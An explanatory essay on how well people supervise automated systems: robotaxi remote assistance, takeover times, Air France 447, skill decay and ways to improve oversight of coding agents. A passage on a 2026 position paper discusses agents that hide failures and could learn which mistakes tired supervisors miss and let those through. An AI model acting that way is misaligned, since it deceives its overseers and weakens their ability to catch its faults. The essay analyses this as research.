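Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the robotaxi company had about 70 human remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. About half of the staff worked in the United States and half in the Philippines.

That ratio is not a fan-out in the original sense, because nobody supervises 43 cars. The remote staff answer specific questions from the cars, such as whether a path around an obstacle is clear, and the driving software decides whether to use the answer. If a car does not detect a failure, it sends no request, and the staff, who do not watch the cars continuously, have no reason to look.

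Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the help its cars received. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The staff could therefore have spent at most about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride on average, including idle time and work after collisions. Within that limit, they could have answered ten brief questions per ride or one long one every few rides.

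In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often their autonomous vehicles need remote help. All seven declined to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate, and he is also working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

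In its reply to Markey, Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would reveal little about its software. It wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers, that answers take seconds on average, and that requests per mile have fallen. Waymo treated the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it gave the number of staff on duty and the approximate fleet size in the same letter.

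Waymo is right that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how much its cars depend on staff, since the cars resolve some requests themselves. But it could have disclosed how many requests do need an answer and how long those take. An outsider could then work out how close the staff are to their limit, as in the example above.

The companies also differ in what happens when nobody answers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey that an Aurora driverless truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its remote staff's workload and, when it is too high, can bring in more people, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. The last option matters most in a surge, because a company can withdraw cars faster than it can train staff.

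Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and the company reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 people on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut the work per vehicle by 85%. That may be feasible on ordinary days, but the more a company bases its staffing on ordinary days, the more an unusual day can exceed what its staff can handle.

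### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a person's confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent a burst of requests, and the staff fell behind.

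According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests began to rise far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and increased its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

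Between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet recorded 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA (2026), both incorrectly describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

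The number of stops is also an imperfect measure of the problem. Waymo noted that the count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic and other drivers, as well as those waiting at dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. But a two-minute stop and a forty-minute one count the same, and Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

One of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for first responders. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles by Waymo's count, and first responders had to move two themselves.

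The blackout was a common cause that raised demand for help across a large area while also filling the roads and giving dispatchers more reasons to call. Under the illustrative numbers above, all 70 operators would be busy if 829 cars each asked about two and a half times an hour instead of once. Cars in every other city that shared the pool would then also have to wait. Each confirmation was probably a sensible precaution when Waymo considered it alone, but the company had not adjusted the precaution for a fleet of thousands of cars that could all ask at once.

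The order in which staff answer requests can also affect delays. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a jam is fifth in the queue, answering the first four requests may not free any cars. Smith speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system, and the company blames only the surge.

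Smith also questioned how to classify a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person. Smith said that a car that just stops in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

Waymo now gives its cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems, but it would not say how many people it had added. Reducing the number of requests seems the most valuable of these changes, because it works even if no extra staff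 are available. However, it only helps in blackouts, and an earthquake or a flood could lead thousands of cars to send a different kind of request at once.

At a hearing on 9 January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled in the outage, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings, who had helped develop the fan-out correction, argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

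### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote operator can also cause a failure by answering promptly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

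The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, most of them driven by people, and none crashed.

Waymo and other companies assured Markey that their software can reject bad advice. This protects against some errors, such as a suggested path that would hit a cyclist the car's sensors have detected. It offers much less protection when the car requests help because its software is uncertain, since software that could reliably identify a wrong answer would have had little need for help. In this case, the car had correctly stopped, and the human's incorrect "No" overrode that decision.

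Markey's office asked whether the operator had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The operator was in Michigan, and the staff without American licences are in the Philippines. Waymo says the typical delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters when the car and the bus are both stationary. The operator may have had a poor view, misread the image or answered too quickly, but the safety board has not yet determined the cause.

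Remote assistance was only part of the problem with school buses. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, and the Austin school district recorded 19 illegal passes in the 2025 school year. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Not all of those incidents are evidence about human operators, and one wrong answer is not enough to calculate an error rate. Waymo measures its operators' correctness but has not published the result.

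### California's 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, California's Vehicle Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, has required robotaxi companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be aware of the situation of all the company's autonomous vehicles on public roads, and be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Officials near a car must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through a voice link in the vehicle. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

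The legislature passed this law in 2024, before the blackout. The California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report when vehicles become immobilised.

The rule addresses the most obvious failure of 20 December, a 53-minute hold that was more than a hundred times the new limit. But it only limits how long officials wait to reach a person, not how long the road stays blocked. San Francisco's fire department told the city that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after someone reaches them. The law also sets no minimum number of operators per vehicle. That is defensible, since the right number depends on how often the cars need help, but it lets companies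 decide how large a surge in requests to prepare for.

The demand for awareness of every vehicle is harder to interpret. Nobody can follow thousands of cars the way a pilot follows one aircraft. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires only that staff on the telephone line have situational awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". A map showing the position and status of every car, with details of the one in question, might satisfy that. It would help an operator find a car that is blocking an ambulance, but not one that is about to pass a school bus.

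### Several coding agents at once

The evidence on supervising several coding agents is mostly anecdotal. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he ran five sessions in his terminal and another five to ten on the web. The programmer Simon Willison also ran several agents at once, but wrote in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025) that he could review and finish only one significant change at a time. He gave the other agents work that needed less attention, such as research and small maintenance tasks. Both are expert users describing their own habits, and neither measured how many faults went undetected.

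The fan-out formula helps explain why such accounts vary so much. In early 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was 45 seconds. At that length, a developer who took 30 seconds to deal with each interruption would have a fan-out of 2.5. An agent that works alone for 30 minutes allows a much higher fan-out, but its work also takes longer to review.

How many agents a developer can supervise depends on how carefully the developer reviews their work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the interaction time was 10.8 minutes for participants who caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. If the neglect time is 30 minutes, a developer with the longer interaction time could supervise about four agents, and one with the shorter time about six. A developer who reviews less thoroughly will therefore appear to have a higher fan-out unless someone also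 counts the defects that get through.

Approval prompts add up in the same way. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than early in a session. Someone supervising five agents, each asking as often as a single agent did, would reach the fiftieth prompt in a fifth of the time. If the decline depends on the number of prompts, as approval fatigue implies, adding agents would tire the supervisor sooner as well as divide their attention.

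Unlike a stopped robotaxi, which can block an ambulance, most coding agents can wait for a human, so a developer can let finished changes queue up in the afternoon and review them the next morning. This works only if the agents produce changes more slowly, on average, than the developer can review them. Otherwise the queue keeps growing, and the developer has to stop some of the agents or start approving changes without reading them.

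## Taking over after a failure

A queue of finished code changes can wait until the next morning, but a failure that is still doing damage often cannot. Recovering from it is a race. The supervisor has to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the harm becomes irreversible:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible*

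The four steps share one time limit, so a supervisor who notices a failure late has less time to think and is less likely to recover. The earlier examples left this out by assuming a fixed 80% chance of recovering from any failure noticed in time. Which step takes longest also matters, because a louder alarm helps a driver who is looking away but not a pilot who has heard it and doesn't know what it means.

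| What the agent controls | Time until harm is irreversible | What usually decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A car in traffic | Seconds | Whether the driver is already watching |
| An airliner at cruising height | Minutes | Whether the crew understand what the aircraft is doing |
| Software with a working backup | Until the last good copy expires, often days or weeks | Whether anyone notices |
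| Software without one | As long as the command takes to run | Whether anything blocks the command beforehand |

In the last case, a person has practically no chance of intervening in time. The PocketOS deletion would have been such a case without the hosting provider's off-site copies.

A backup can extend the time available to undo a failure from seconds to weeks, but most organisations eventually delete old copies, so a failure that goes unnoticed for too long can become permanent even if the backup worked perfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a migration drops some customer records and it takes 10 days on average for anyone to notice, with the same chance of noticing every day. A company that keeps its backups for 7 days will find the loss too late about half the time. Keeping them for 30 days reduces that to 5%.

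A good backup isn't enough to repair the damage, because restoring the whole database from it would erase every order customers have placed since. Someone has to find the missing records in the backup and merge them into the current database, which requires knowing what the migration did.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeover times most thoroughly in cars. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator, often playing a game or reading, while the car drives itself. The car then signals the person to take over, and the researchers time the first steering or braking response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

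Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, doing something that needed their eyes, or facing their first takeover of the experiment. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, and faster when the situation was urgent. So 2.7 seconds is not a fixed human limit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency.

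A warning timed for the average driver is too short for slower drivers. In a hypothetical example, half of drivers respond within 2.5 seconds and the average is 2.8 seconds. The times follow a lognormal distribution (log standard deviation 0.5), which has the long upper tail typical of reaction times. With 5 seconds' warning, about 1 driver in 12 would respond too late, and with 7 seconds, about 1 in 50 would. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions with slower averages, so distraction delays the slowest drivers most.

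Drivers also take longer to regain control than to make a first response. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over from an automated car. Almost all takeover experiments begin with a request to take over. A car that doesn't detect its own failure makes no request, so the driver has to notice the problem first, and none of these times include how long that takes.

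### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report* (2012). The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The captain had left for his rest break a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

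One of the pilots announced almost immediately that he had the controls, which would count as an excellent response in a takeover experiment. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

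The crew noticed the disconnection and acted within seconds, but they never understood what was happening. The faulty speed readings lasted only about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have stayed safe if the crew had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged.

The stall warning also made the problem harder to diagnose. It depended on a sensor reading that the computers treated as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

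The BEA had also studied 13 earlier incidents in which crews lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. All the crews kept control, mostly staying within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude. Crews can therefore survive a sudden handover even when it surprises them, and the accident cannot show how often such handovers go wrong.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Human-factors researchers would say that the Air France crew had lost situation awareness. Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor is "out of the loop" when they have lost situation awareness while a machine did the work and cannot readily take over.

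Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people take over from failed automation in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends choices using built-in rules. Their control ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving them all to the system. At the levels in between, the system made suggestions, acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed it. The system then failed, and all participants had to decide unaided.

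People who had worked with more automation had less situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. They could still perceive the basic facts of the situation but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people watch a decision being made without doing the thinking they would need to make the next one.

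That description fits a developer who reads an agent's finished code without having worked out how to write it. But the experiment had only one task, so it leaves out the competing demands on attention that most supervisors face. It also measured a delay in deciding, which can be fatal in a car but may not matter to a developer.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If Endsley and Kiris are right, improving an agent has a downside. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies attention, called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails.

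Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the set-ups in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of 1 means that the results always rose with automation, and −1 that they always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
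|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The clearest result is the benefit while the automation worked. The results for workload and situation awareness are borderline. Onnasch and colleagues considered only whether each difference was statistically significant, not its size, so the correlations can't show how much worse people performed after a breakdown. Results also varied between experiments. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of 30 people, situation awareness improved with more automation, and the amount of automation hardly affected performance after a breakdown.

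Performance after a breakdown seemed to decline much more when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Agents are well past that boundary, since they also carry out the actions they choose. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two measured performance after a breakdown. The average correlation with performance in those two was −0.90, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had helped to run both. The boundary is a sensible hypothesis, but there is very little evidence for it.

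Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, doubt that the effect applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship between air traffic controllers' performance and the degree of automation.

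In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a realistic simulator of a whole plant. The crews followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

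Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve stuck, but the computerised procedures kept working. An aid designed to help crews manage faults might well improve how they handle one. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, not what the readings currently showed. In their own ratings, the crews did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

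The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition. By a standard calculation, comparing two conditions across eight crews would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so a fairly large difference could exist even though the experiment found none. Endsley added in 2024 that every scenario involved a valve stuck open, so crews would have been expecting trouble after the first one.

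Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall*. In their later rejoinder to Endsley, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that calling their measure unvalidated is a weak criticism, because nobody has adequately validated any measure of situation awareness for plants of this kind.

The slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describe a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, with operators who were unfamiliar with such a system. The researchers searched the results for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined those cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline was absent. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people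 handled failures. The slides describe the participants in the 2002 experiment as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another, so it is weaker evidence about professionals than it might seem.

The two sides are partly studying different events. The laboratory experiments mostly test people who must do the job themselves because their aid has stopped working, while the plant experiment tests people whose aid keeps working when something else breaks. A developer whose coding agent has corrupted a database is closer to the laboratory case, and one whose agent is helping to repair a failed server is closer to the plant case. The lumberjack effect seems real for novices who lose their aid. Hardly anyone has tested professionals in that situation, so it is unclear whether they suffer from the effect to the same degree.

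### Skills that fade

A supervisor can fall out of the loop within minutes and may need only minutes to get back in. Skill loss is slower and harder to reverse, and the evidence for it comes from three quite different kinds of study.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

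The distinction between hand skills and thinking skills is useful because a supervisor of software agents needs only the second kind. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career. Without an earlier test or a comparison group, they could not show that the pilots had once been better, or that automation had made them worse. Mind-wandering could also be a result of weaker thinking skills rather than a cause, if pilots who find navigation hard pay less attention to it.

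*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a decline. It uses records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

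All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and a fall of a fifth within three months would be alarming. But no comparison centres went without AI, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. If the decline was real, the doctors may have lost some ability, or they may have become used to waiting for the system to highlight a polyp and looked less carefully without it, which would be much easier to fix.

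*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) used a randomised experiment to isolate the effect of AI assistance. The 52 programmers, most of them junior, worked on two tasks using a Python library they did not know, and half of them had an AI assistant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, that half averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill they would need to find a fault in an agent's code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

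Random assignment makes it very likely that the assistant caused the lower scores. But the experiment used a chat assistant and measured what people failed to learn in about an hour. It doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much higher than those who had it write all the code. They chose how to use it, though, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater curiosity or ability.

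The study with the strongest design tests learning, and the two that test experienced professionals cannot establish the cause. All three agree well enough to give employers reason to worry if their junior developers mostly supervise agents. The evidence that supervising agents makes senior developers worse is considerably weaker.

### What Patriot crews needed to know

The American Patriot air-defence system can detect, classify and engage targets largely by itself. In 2003 it shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles this way, but it also shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, attribute the loss of the aircraft to the system misclassifying tracks. They describe how automation had turned the crews from operators into supervisors, and warn of the resulting loss of situation awareness and decay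 of skill.

In March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused more on recognising general threats than on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The investigators thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the battery's crew had held fire.

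The crew therefore needed to doubt the machine within a minute. To do that, they had to know what a real missile of this kind would look like on the display, which ones the enemy had, and how the software makes mistakes. An operator who tracks aircraft by hand would learn some of this from ordinary work, but a supervisor whose system handles the ordinary tracks correctly gets little practice before having to judge the ones it gets wrong.

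John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot, argued from such cases that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised the army for relying on routine drills that did not prepare crews for unusual situations. His argument goes further than Bainbridge's point about training. In Hawley's view, it is a mistake for an organisation to automate a job so that it can staff it with less experienced people.

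The argument is persuasive, but it comes from analysing failures after the event, not from an experiment that randomly assigned novices and experts to Patriot batteries. A small programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some support, since advanced programmers caught far more silent defects than beginners did. Even a very knowledgeable crew, though, will sometimes be wrong when it has only a minute to decide.

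Hawley and colleagues admitted in 2005 that researchers did not understand well what the supervisor's job in air defence involved or how to prepare people for it, even though the army had been using the system for two decades.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these concerns in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and knowledge that supervision requires, and that the way companies now build agents makes this worse. It is a position paper with no new data, so its strength depends on the studies it cites.

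They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers train and evaluate many models partly on whether people approve of their results. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Supervisors would then have even less reason to look closely. In the worst case, an agent could learn which failures people tend to miss and let those through.

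The evidence is strongest for fatigue within a session. The testers who stopped fewer dangerous commands as they saw more of Anthropic's permission prompts were overseeing an agent, so that result is directly relevant to the claim. But it can't show whether they would have recovered after a night's sleep.

The evidence for lasting harm is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite the colonoscopy study, in which doctors did the examinations themselves with AI help, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. The lower connectivity may only mean that the writers were doing less of the work at the time. For developers, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on interviews, including those by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which record what people do and how they feel about it. None of these studies tested how well people catch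 an agent's mistakes before and after months of supervising one.

The slogan also attributes the loss of skill to oversight, when delegation probably causes it. Someone who delegated all their work to an agent and never checked it would get even less practice than someone who checked it carefully. The results for Casner's pilots and for the programmers who asked for explanations suggest that staying mentally involved protects skill, though neither result establishes cause. If so, the harm comes from superficial oversight, and careful oversight might even slow the loss of skill.

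The feedback loop remains a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Each link is plausible, since people do prefer agreeable models and agents do sometimes hide failures. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no study showing that approvals from tired supervisors have changed how an agent behaves. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. That would weaken this loop but also remove human judgement from the process.

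Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This argument is reasonable for live monitoring but weaker for finished work, which a reviewer can judge much as they would search results.

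There is also some evidence that people adapt. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants got better at catching silent defects within a single session, but only after someone told them how their earlier solutions had really performed. In ordinary work, a supervisor who misses a silent failure may not hear about it for months, if at all.

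## Which measures improve supervision

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught more silent defects after they learned how many they had missed. Employers can give supervisors this kind of feedback, provide better displays, ask them to make fewer decisions, or limit the damage an agent can do when nobody notices a failure. Controlled experiments support some of these measures, but most of these experiments tested volunteers who supervised a simulated system for an hour or two.

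### Practice at noticing failures

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught each one. Screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and managers learn how many each screener misses.

Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had shown in baggage experiments that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2007, they published tests of possible remedies. Several methods of getting people to report more targets failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People kept the better criterion for reporting a target during the periods of rare targets that followed.

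Planted faults could help code reviewers in a similar way. The ideal observer in the earlier table caught 10% of failures when 1% of cases were failures, and 46% when 10% were. Suppose that observer reviews 1,000 changes, 10 of them faulty. Adding 100 planted faults would raise the share of faulty changes to 10%, and the observer would catch four or five of the 10 real faults instead of one. The observer would also have to do 100 extra reviews and would raise about 18 false alarms instead of almost none. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults, and somebody has to make sure none of them reaches customers.

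Another remedy is to return the task to the person temporarily. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored the engines. They caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout. The manual period worked about equally well when it was given only to participants who had been monitoring poorly.

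Ten minutes of manual work in 90 is a modest amount of time, but the experiment followed people for only another 40 minutes of automation. A developer who writes a change by hand gives up more time and might need to do it often. The practice could also help preserve the skills needed to recover from a failure, but the experiment did not test this.

Training can include failures too. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but the training did not reliably prevent them from following a wrong diagnosis. An employer using this method with coding agents would have to keep updating the examples, because a new model may fail in new ways.

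The feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment worked in a similar way, but every participant received it, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Mackworth found in his clock experiments that breaks help people who have to watch continuously. European aviation security rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. Covering one screen continuously therefore takes one and a half people, although screeners can do other work during their time away from the images. Rotation suits baggage screening because each bag is a separate job. But someone who takes over supervising a half-finished database migration has to learn what has happened so far, and may miss more at first than the tired person they replaced.

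An employer could also monitor the supervisor's attention. A camera can detect a driver looking at a phone, but inattentive reading is harder to detect. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart rate and breathing, and none of these reliably showed whether someone would catch a silent defect. Pauses were more informative, as participants were not typing for 62% of their time on tasks where they fixed the defect, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. Requiring a minimum review time might not help, though, because people could satisfy the rule by leaving the window open.

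### Showing the agent's reasoning

Supervisors may more easily spot a bad reason for a recommendation if they can see why the agent made it. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Participants led a simulated convoy of three vehicles while looking for threats and answering messages. A software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong.

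Each of the two experiments had 60 participants, divided into three groups of 20. One group saw only the agent's recommendation, another also saw its reasons, and the last also saw how old its information was. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In the second, it also showed hazards on the alternative. The table gives the average number of wrong recommendations, out of six, that participants accepted.

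| What the agent displayed | Hazards on current route only | Hazards on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Recommendation, reasons and age of information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

Including reasons helped substantially in the first experiment. Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit, probably because participants could not tell how much weight to give a six-hour-old report compared with a one-hour-old one. In the second experiment, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

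Participants who could see hazards on both routes did well even without the agent's reasons. The two experiments used different people, so comparisons between them are weaker than those within each experiment. Still, the result suggests that evidence a supervisor can check independently may help as much as an explanation. In the database migration, such evidence would include record counts from before and after.

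In the first experiment, participants also said they trusted the agent least with the display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances. A company that picks the display users say they trust most could therefore get more wrong acceptances. The agent was wrong a third of the time, though, and people might read its reasons less carefully if it were nearly always right.

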